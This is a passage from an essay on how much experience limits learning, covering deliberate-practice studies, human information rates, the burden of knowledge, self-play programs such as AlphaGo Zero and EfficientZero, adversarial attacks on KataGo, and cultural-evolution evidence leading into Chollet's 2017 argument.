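The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought that what people do in those hours matters more than the total. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. The students whose professors thought they might have international careers as soloists had practiced alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18. Good but less outstanding students had averaged 5,301 hours, and students training to be music teachers had averaged 3,420.

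Ericsson called the useful kind of work deliberate practice. It consists of exercises, usually set by a teacher, that target a specific weakness, give quick feedback and are slightly too hard for the learner. Playing for fun doesn't count. That would explain why enthusiasts can play chess or golf for tens of thousands of hours and remain amateurs, as an article on chess in *Scientific American* (2007) notes. Better training may also explain why chess prodigies have become younger. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and by the time of the article the record was 12 years and seven months. Children could by then study far more master games and play against strong programs whenever they liked.

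In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies of deliberate practice with more than 11,000 participants. Practice accounted for 26 percent of the variance in performance in games, 21 percent in music, 18 percent in sports, 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. A 2018 correction changed these figures by at most about two percentage points. The figure for games means that someone one standard deviation above average in practice would, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average in skill. In other work, summarized by the British Psychological Society, Hambrick and his colleagues concluded that practice is necessary for expertise but far from sufficient. Starting age, intelligence and working memory also matter, and an early start helps even after allowing for the extra practice it brings.

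Ericsson replied that the meta-analysis had included many activities that were not deliberate practice, such as group lessons and ordinary play. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalyzed the studies that they thought did measure deliberate practice. In those studies, practice accounted for 29 percent of the variance, or 61 percent after a correction for errors in measuring practice and performance. The objection is reasonable, but it risks guaranteeing the result, because researchers could end up counting only the practice that works.

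Macnamara and Megha Maitra also repeated the violin study in 2019, with interviewers who did not know how good each student was. By age 20, the weakest group had practiced about 6,000 hours, again much less than the others. But the best students had practiced no more than the good ones, with both groups at around 11,000 hours.

So hours of practice do not determine how good a person gets. The results weaken the broader argument about experience less, because *experience* also includes the quality of teaching and everything learned outside practice. These are part of the unexplained variance, along with inherited differences and people's faulty memories of how much they practiced. Nearly everyone in the studies had also practiced a good deal. If the violin study had included people who had never held a violin, practice would have explained far more of the variance.

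The low figure for professions is the hardest to interpret because it comes from few studies and performance at work is difficult to measure. Many jobs also give slow or unclear feedback, as political forecasting does, so more years in them may not bring much more skill.

### From two bits per second to ten

An hour of experience can contain a lot of information or very little, so some researchers measure experience in bits instead of hours. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten such questions, or ten bits.

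The psychologist Thomas Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, used this measure in 1986 to estimate how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a faint memory would help. To allow for lucky guesses, Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. For example, if people look at a photograph for five seconds and can later pick it out from about a thousand similar ones, they have retained ten bits, or two per second.

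Landauer found a rate of nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that makes about 3 × 10⁹ bits, or 370 megabytes, if the person forgets nothing more. Merkle puts the total at somewhat over 10⁹ bits, but he thinks it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The total also leaves out physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Moravec estimates that the brain can store 10¹⁴ bytes, about 270,000 times as much as the 370 megabytes, so a lack of storage space probably doesn't stop people from learning more.

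*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) examines how fast people can take in information and act on it, whether or not they remember it later. An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits per second. Perception isn't much faster. In blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, competitors memorize a scrambled cube before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-holder memorized the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The table gives some of the other rates in the paper.

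| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

The rates vary by a factor of ten, and Zheng and Meister take 10 bits per second as typical. The senses take in far more. Each of the six million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the whole eye. People therefore use about one bit in every hundred million that reaches them. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the whole person.

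At that rate, someone who lived to 100 and never slept would take in 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Eighty years of 16-hour days would come to about 2 gigabytes.

If these figures are roughly right, they count against Chollet's claim that the environment is the bottleneck. The environment offers far more information than anyone uses, and the bottleneck is inside the brain. Zheng and Meister don't know why the brain can follow only one train of thought at a time, when the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to control 5,000 flies. They suggest that early brains evolved to steer a single body through a single place, and that human thinking inherited this design. A machine would not have to be built the same way.

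The rate doesn't explain why mastering chess takes ten years, either. Specifying a piece and its square takes about ten bits, so 50,000 patterns of five pieces each come to 2.5 million bits. At ten bits per second, a player could look through all of them in about 70 hours. The other thousands of hours presumably go into finding out which patterns matter, learning what to do when they appear, and remembering them. Someone who learned more from each game could need far fewer hours, even at the same ten bits per second.

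### What the ten bits leave out

The figure of ten bits depends on what counts as information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a particular task. For typing, it excludes how hard someone hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text, but for piano playing it would include this force because it changes the music.

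The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure ignores the unconscious control of movement. Someone walking on rough ground, for example, constantly makes small corrections without thinking about them. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the two neuroscientists think this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and handles most of the information that passes through a person. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the case for the figure nearly airtight for conscious tasks.

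According to Zheng and Meister, many people's feeling that they take in a whole scene at a glance is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the center of gaze and people can look wherever they want detail. They suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. They also consider an artist known for drawing entire cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings from a 45-minute flight, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in only about four bits per second.

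A harder question is how much people learn from what they see without noticing or being able to report it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it could be a great deal. He counts all the data that the eyes send to the brain. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in remarks quoted in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* he puts the capacity of the optic nerve at about one megabyte per second:

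16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes

LeCun rounds this to 10¹⁴ bytes. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about the same amount and would take a person 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. An earlier version of the calculation, which Xie and Alanwar cite, put the child's visual input at 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times the text in the largest training sets. But a child hears far fewer words than a large language model trains on.

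At ten bits per second, the child would take in only 72 megabytes in the same 16,000 hours. LeCun's figure, 58 terabytes, is 800,000 times larger. The difference affects comparisons of sample efficiency, because a child who learned from 72 megabytes would be an extremely efficient learner, while one who needed 58 terabytes might be no more efficient than a machine.

The right figure depends on how much of the visual stream a child learns from. Much of the stream is repetitive, because each moment looks much like the one before. LeCun regards this repetition as useful, because a learner can teach itself by predicting one part of a scene from another. Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain keeps much of the stream. They cite an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. An animal normally sees lines at all angles across 180 degrees,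 but these kittens saw only a range of about 40 degrees. Learning this narrower range takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information.

However, learning which angles are common is a small part of learning to see. A child also learns what a cup looks like from behind and what happens when it rolls off a table. Nobody has measured how many bits that takes, so the evidence from kittens doesn't show how much experience a child needs to learn to see.

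People born blind are better evidence, because they miss nearly all of LeCun's visual data and still learn to talk and reason. Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted people largely agree about the shape, texture and size of animals, and differ mainly about color. General intelligence therefore doesn't require 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. But blind children get plenty of other experience. Touch delivers about a tenth as much information as sight, according to a rough estimate from the 1980s.

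### The burden of knowledge

Humanity's total knowledge keeps growing, and every new researcher starts with none of it. The economist Benjamin Jones called the result the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 study. He reasoned that if reaching the edge of a field takes longer than it used to, researchers can study for longer, specialize more narrowly or rely on colleagues for what they don't know. Inventors would then produce their first inventions later in life, work in larger teams and change fields less often.

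Jones tested this with US patents from 1975 to 1999, matching inventors to public records of their birth dates. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The number of inventors per patent grew by about 17 percent per decade, and the probability that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6 percent. Fields with more prior knowledge to learn had larger teams and more specialized inventors. The age at first patent hardly differed between fields. This is consistent with Jones's theory, because people entering a demanding field can narrow their specialty instead of studying for longer.

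Six tenths of a year per decade adds up to six years in a century. In a 2010 study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones found that their average age at the time of their major work had risen by about six years over the twentieth century. They also began producing important work about eight years later and did not make up for it by being more productive in old age, so the most creative part of their careers became shorter.

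This is the clearest evidence that learning time constrains human discovery. Libraries already hold far more than anyone can read, so it doesn't show that people lack experience to learn from. They are constrained because they learn slowly, work for a few decades and cannot copy what they know into a successor. A learner without those limits would be much less constrained, although it would still have to wait for new experiments.

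Some of Jones's trends have other possible explanations. Cheap travel and email make teams easier to run, and young scientists may start later because jobs are scarce. Teams have grown almost everywhere. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi found in 2007 that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, but this growth alone doesn't show that knowledge was the cause.

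The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a better test. Soviet mathematicians had done outstanding work in some subfields, much of it unknown in the West, and a great deal of it became available around 1990. Mathematicians in those subfields suddenly had more new work to learn than those in other subfields. In a 2016 study, Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet work had been strong, and that mathematicians there became more specialized. Email reached all of mathematics, so it can't easily explain the difference between subfields.

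The burden can also lighten for a while. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics done by people aged 30 or younger rose in the early twentieth century and peaked at 31 percent in 1923, when physicists were developing quantum mechanics. The new theory made much of the older physics less useful, so young physicists had less to learn first. As the literature on quantum mechanics grew, prizewinning work by physicists that young became rare again.

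## Games in which machines made their own experience, from 1997

A machine can avoid the burden of knowledge if it discovers for itself what it needs. This first happened at the highest level in board games. Over twenty years, the best programs went from using knowledge people had written into them to learning from records of human games, and then to learning only from games they played against themselves.

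### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. According to slides on its design from the chip conference Hot Chips, it ran on 30 linked computers with 16 chess chips each and examined an average of 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes, a typical time for a tournament move. Looking ahead helps only if the program can tell good positions from bad ones, so the designers set out to put every rule of judgment from chess books onto the chips, along with rules for the known weaknesses of chess computers. Nearly all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was therefore built in by its engineers, using what people had learned from centuries of play.

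This worked much less well for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and programs that judged them by handwritten rules had reached only a strong amateur level.

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to judge positions instead. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake and colleagues, 2016), a neural network first learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games between human experts. The program then improved through *self-play*, 30 million games against copies of itself, and DeepMind repeated this stage several times. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. By then it had effectively learned from 100 million games or more, while Lake and colleagues estimate that Lee had played about 50,000 in his life.

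### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program, which DeepMind announced in October 2017. Its network started with random parameters. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

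Before each move, the program explores possible continuations 1,600 times. It favors moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average score of every move that led there. The program then turns the number of times it explored each move into a new probability. If 960 of the 1,600 explorations began with the same move, that move gets a probability of 0.6. These probabilities usually favor much stronger moves than the network's own ratings do.

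The program picks its moves from these probabilities and plays on until the game ends and the rules decide the winner. It stores each position with the search's probabilities and the final result. Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move a, πₐ is the probability from the search and pₐ is the network's probability. The last term penalizes large values of the parameters θ. If the network had given the move in the example a probability of 0.1, training would push that probability toward 0.6. The next search then starts from better suggestions and finds still better moves.

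A program can learn so much about Go without a teacher because the rules already determine the best move in every position, though working it out is difficult. Each search works out a few more consequences of the rules, and training stores them in the network for later searches to build on. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians undervalued this work of drawing out consequences.

### A hundred lifetimes of Go in three days

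After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had been trained partly on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

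The team also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It was better than the self-taught program at predicting professionals' moves, but was losing to it within a day. Training on human games helped at first but later limited how well the network could play.

AlphaGo Zero still needed far more experience than any person gets. Its 4.9 million games are about a hundred times the 50,000 that Lee had played. It averaged 19 games a second, so it matched Lee's total in about 45 minutes. The longer run had 580 times as many games as Lee had played. The program surpassed people by playing more games, at a speed no person could match, rather than by learning more from each game.

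Mastery took an enormous amount of experience, which supports one part of the experience argument. But the result contradicts the other part, that machines can't get enough experience, at least for Go. The result soon became evidence in the dispute between Chollet and MIRI.

Other results from the same work show that experience was not the only thing that mattered. AlphaGo had learned from at least 20 times as many games and was much weaker, although its games were less informative because it had not used a full search to choose every move. A comparison with and without search gives clearer evidence. With five seconds to search before each move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about three games in four. The same network without any search was rated 3,055, below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion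 in 2015. The two players had the same experience and differed only in how much computation they did before each move.

The method also worked for other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours each. But it had to learn each game from scratch. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, whereas a person who takes up a second board game already knows what it means to sacrifice a piece or set a trap.

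### Two hours of Atari

Video games made it easier to compare how much people and programs learn from the same amount of play. In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It did at least as well as a professional games tester on 29 of them. But the tester had practiced each game for about two hours, while Lake and colleagues calculate that DQN had played each for 924 hours.

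"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" examines *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, DQN scored less than 10 percent of what the tester did. A later version eventually reached 83 percent, but after two hours it scored barely better than random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or beat the tester within 20 minutes.

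The human players had spent decades among objects that move, fall and block one another, and had probably played other video games. Lake and his co-authors agree that this gave the players an advantage, and say that machines lack just this richer starting point. They take no firm position on how much of it is inherited and how much comes from childhood experience. The comparison therefore shows that adults learn new games quickly, but not that the human brain is the better learner.

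In 2021 EfficientZero, a program without any such background, beat the human score on average (Ye, Liu and colleagues, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, 2021). It plays each game for the equivalent of two hours and from this learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. It searches through those predictions much as AlphaGo Zero searches through legal moves. The table compares it with other learners on 26 games. A score of 0 percent matches random play, and 100 percent matches a person who has also had two hours of practice.

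| Learner | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 hours | 100% | 100% |
| DQN | about 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero, on which EfficientZero is based | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |

MuZero and EfficientZero had the same amount of play, so comparing them comes close to a direct test of the experience argument. EfficientZero's median score was almost five times as high. The change that helped most was comparing the model's prediction of the next situation with what came next. This gives the program hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step, whereas MuZero relied mainly on rewards and estimates of future rewards. Without that change, EfficientZero's mean score fell from 194 to 88 percent. Better algorithms therefore added a great deal, because the program learned more from each hour of play.

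EfficientZero's scores varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. It beat the person in 14 of the 26. In *Breakout* it scored 14 times as high as the person, and without that game its mean would be about 145 percent. In *Frostbite* it scored 296 points against the person's 4,335. The human standard is also modest, because a person with two hours of practice is still close to a beginner.

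### Learning new games in 2025 and 2026

Two hours of Atari is still a standard test of sample efficiency. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses an average that drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so that games like *Breakout* can't dominate it. On this measure, an existing program called BBF reached 84 percent of the human level, and five such networks that pooled their estimates reached 96 percent. A single network about as large as the five together reached 72 percent, so the extra size helped only when it was divided among several networks. The team trained all three less intensively than BBF's designers recommend, to save computing time, and expects higher scores with more training.

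Other researchers want one network to learn many games. The program in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reached 110 percent of the human score with a single model for all the games. Some games remain hard for most methods. In *Alien*, the human score is 7,128 points, but five programs compared in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored between 728 and 1,183. The set of 26 games also excludes those that need extensive exploration or a long memory.

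New games with unfamiliar rules are a stricter test. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and programs had ten lives to learn each of ten games. The median participant solved nine. A program that builds an explicit model of each game, and looks for the actions it will learn most from, solved all ten. A version of DQN did not complete any level. The successful program is probably efficient partly because its designers chose how it would represent a game.

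Language models can now learn some new games about as well as good human players. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, players are promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch but not for working hard. Players had five or ten attempts at each game, and the models could keep notes, but their parameters stayed fixed. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, averaged 80.1 points on its best attempts, against 84.3 for the best human player and 75.1 for the top five humans together. Over all attempts, the model averaged 61.0 and the best human 53.5. The top human players tried more varied strategies, while models tended to settle for one that partly worked.

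Unlike EfficientZero, which started from scratch, these models had been trained on a vast amount of text before their first attempt, which gave them something like an adult's head start. The result shows that a trained machine can learn an unfamiliar task from a handful of attempts, but not that these models need as little experience over a lifetime as people do.

### The Go program that amateurs could have saved

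Programs trained by self-play turned out to be vulnerable to opponents trained specifically to exploit them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent was trained with less than 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

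The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. More computation helped KataGo only a little, since the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

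Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had begun some of its self-play games from positions containing such rings. The program learned to beat the original adversary, but a new one using a larger ring won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 percent of games. This defense did help when KataGo had more time to think. At 4,096 positions per move, the fresh adversary won only 4 percent, though the one from the ninth round still won 42 percent at 65,536.
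- They also trained a new program with a different type of network, in case the old type was to blame. It played at the level of top professionals and lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack.

The team suspects that self-play is one cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters a strategy that neither side would choose, so it can play tens of millions of games without learning to judge a large ring correctly. This fits the experience argument well, because the program failed where it had little experience.

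But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because the repaired programs had seen many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. People find all the variations about equally easy to handle, and an expert can explain the defense to a novice in a few words. The programs learned particular cases instead of the general idea that people grasp. More games of the same kind might never fix that, but a better way of learning could.

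### Why Go is easier than most of life

All these programs depended on conditions that are rare outside games. Silver and colleagues report giving AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, the legal moves in every position, a way to score a finished game, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. Under the usual human rules, a game that stops early may have no definite score, so the team trained the program with stricter rules designed for computers.

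Simulated games of Go also cost almost nothing to run and harm nobody. Each takes a fraction of a second of shared machine time, so AlphaGo Zero could play about 19 a second and lose millions while it learned. A drug researcher can't run clinical trials at that rate. EfficientZero shows that a program doesn't need to be given the rules if it learns to predict their effects, but it still needs a game it can restart at will and a score that measures how well it did.

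Some other work meets these conditions, such as formal proof, which has exact rules and can be checked by a computer. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on such tasks. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar methods to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. In those fields a program can practice on a simulation, but what it learns will be only as good as the simulation, and finding the simulation's errors takes real experiments. No accurate simulator exists for the work of a diplomat or a company director, and people disagree about what would count as a good score.

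Self-play therefore shows that a machine can learn from experience that doesn't come from people, and that its skill need not stop at the human level. It doesn't show that a machine can produce useful experience about a world whose rules nobody has written down. Researchers found KataGo's weakness by playing a huge number of games against a frozen copy of the program, which is easy to do in Go. A similar weakness in a system that gives medical or military advice would be much harder to find before it did damage.

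## The argument that experience and culture bound every mind, 2007 to 2017

AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but a child who takes up the game learns what centuries of players have worked out. Some anthropologists and psychologists think most human ability comes from earlier generations in this way, and that people outdo other animals much more because of knowledge passed down to them than because of individual cleverness. In 2017 Chollet used a version of this idea to argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky replied that December, almost paragraph by paragraph.

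### Apes and toddlers take the same tests

The human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. If the extra tissue improves thinking in general, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of mental task. If it mainly helps people learn from one another, young children should do much better than apes on social tasks and about as well on the rest.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could already talk but were years from starting school. All the participants did the same 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other people, which took three to five hours in total. The table gives the share of correct answers overall and on some tasks.

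| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a hidden reward that changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
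| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, though each group did better on some of them. On the social tasks the children scored about twice as high as the apes, and the widest gap was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and use them to acquire their other skills, including mathematics. They also allowed that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children did better on three tasks that required them to work out a physical cause before acting.

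The tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

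The gap in learning from others is harder to dismiss, and it counts against the simplest version of the experience argument. The apes had grown up in close contact with their human caretakers, yet they rarely learned from a demonstration. Their upbringing still differed a great deal from a German toddler's, so the comparison isn't perfect. But it suggests that children bring a prior that lets them learn more than apes would from the same experience.

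Comparisons between zoo animals are fairer because the animals live in similar conditions. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are more solitary in the wild. They think that evolving to learn socially also made the Sumatrans better at learning alone. If so, learning from others and general problem-solving are less separate skills than they appeared from the toddlers' scores.

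### Explorers who starved where others lived well

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for culture in a 2015 book. In a lecture based on it, *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) argued that people owe their success to inherited know-how, which he likened to software, rather than to the brain's hardware. Some of his evidence comes from explorers who had good brains but the wrong knowledge.

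In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions set out to cross Australia from south to north. Henrich and McElreath report in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that the food ran out on the way back and one man died on the march. The other three failed to trap birds and rats, and they couldn't catch the fish in the creek where they lived, though local people often gave them some. They had seen these people make bread from the spores of nardoo, an aquatic fern, so they made their own. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the local Yandruwandha people roasted the spores, ground them with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. The explorers didn't know this procedure. Burke and his deputy, William Wills, died after weeks of eating what seemed to be enough. John King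 survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call such cases the lost European explorer experiment. Sir John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage had two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped it off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846, and everyone eventually died. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbor means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

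Whole populations can lose such knowledge too. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, its people lost or never developed bone tools, fishing nets and fitted clothing for the cold. By the time Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that a small group has too few skilled people to learn from, so it forgets techniques faster than it reinvents them. But the Tasmanians may just have had less use for the missing tools.

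That objection doesn't hold for the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't make them. Around 1862 a group from Baffin Island reintroduced them, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. For about 40 years, intelligent people who badly needed kayaks had failed to reinvent them.

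Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna reproduced some of this in a laboratory with 100 participants. Each tried to copy a picture using complicated image-editing software, then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next generation of participants. Some participants could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone in the five-predecessor group was more skilled than anyone in the one-predecessor group. A second experiment started with experts, and skill declined more slowly when people had more predecessors.

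These results support the conclusion that most of what any person can do, from counting to making bread, is something that person could not have invented alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population for generations, can produce techniques far beyond what any single genius could invent. Its example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People can make it edible by extensive soaking and toasting, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. Nobody can learn the full procedure from one meal, because the harm comes too late. This is the most convincing form of the experience argument, since more thinking cannot replace a result that takes years to appear.

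The further inference to a limit on all minds is much weaker. Burke and his hosts had the same kind of brain, so their story shows only what experience adds. Finding out what a better brain would add requires comparing different brains with the same experience. Amundsen learned in two winters skills that had taken generations to develop, which suggests how much a good learner can gain.

The anthropologists still think the brain matters. Boyd and his co-authors think the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and at reasoning about causes and other minds. Henrich argues that culture drove the growth of the human brain, because larger brains could store and pass on more of it. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which individual reasoning played an important part in innovation,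 even though groups built more complex objects than anyone could build alone in the same time.

### Chollet's argument

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, extended the argument from people to machines. Its target was Good's prediction that machines would design ever smarter machines. The main steps are these:

1. Intelligence is specific to a situation. A human is good at being human and an octopus at being an octopus, and no intelligence is general.
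2. A mind depends on its body, upbringing and surroundings. Improving only the brain is therefore like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, which does not raise the factory's output.
3. People with very high IQs don't achieve proportionally more than others.
4. So a superhuman brain in a human body in today's world would probably become no more capable than a smart person.

Chollet added that human intelligence exists mostly outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He thought that civilization as a whole may build superhuman AI, but that no single machine could then improve on itself any more than a single person can.

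### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet based his claim that no intelligence is general on the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that search for the best answer to a problem by trying possibilities one after another. Averaged over every possible problem, all such methods, including random guessing, do equally well, provided they never try the same possibility twice.

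For example, three coin tosses can come out in eight ways. Someone who predicts that the third toss will match the second is right in four of them, and someone who predicts the opposite is right in the other four. After a thousand heads in a row, one possible sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so if every sequence is equally likely, the thousand heads don't help predict the next toss.

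In his reply, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here. He argues that treating all sequences as equally likely means assuming a world that is almost pure noise, whereas the real world is full of patterns. For example, electrons have the same charge today as they had yesterday. Some ways of learning therefore work in many more situations than others, and it makes sense to call them more general. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show limits on AI was "not a promising sign".

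Yudkowsky used coin tosses to illustrate how some learners are more general than others. One of his examples was Laplace's rule, which estimates how often a coin lands heads from the tosses so far. A numerical version shows how little accuracy a learner loses by being more general. Suppose that three forecasters state the probability of heads before each of 200 tosses. Each receives a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits per toss, where *p* is the probability it gave to the side that came up. The penalty for a forecast of 50 percent is always one bit, while the penalty for a confident forecast is smaller if it is right and much larger if it is wrong.

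| Forecaster | Fair coin (100 heads) | Biased coin (146 heads) | Heads, tails, tails, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives heads 50% | 200 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Always gives heads 73% | 234 bits | 168 bits | 282 bits |
| Laplace's rule | 204 bits | 172 bits | 188 bits |

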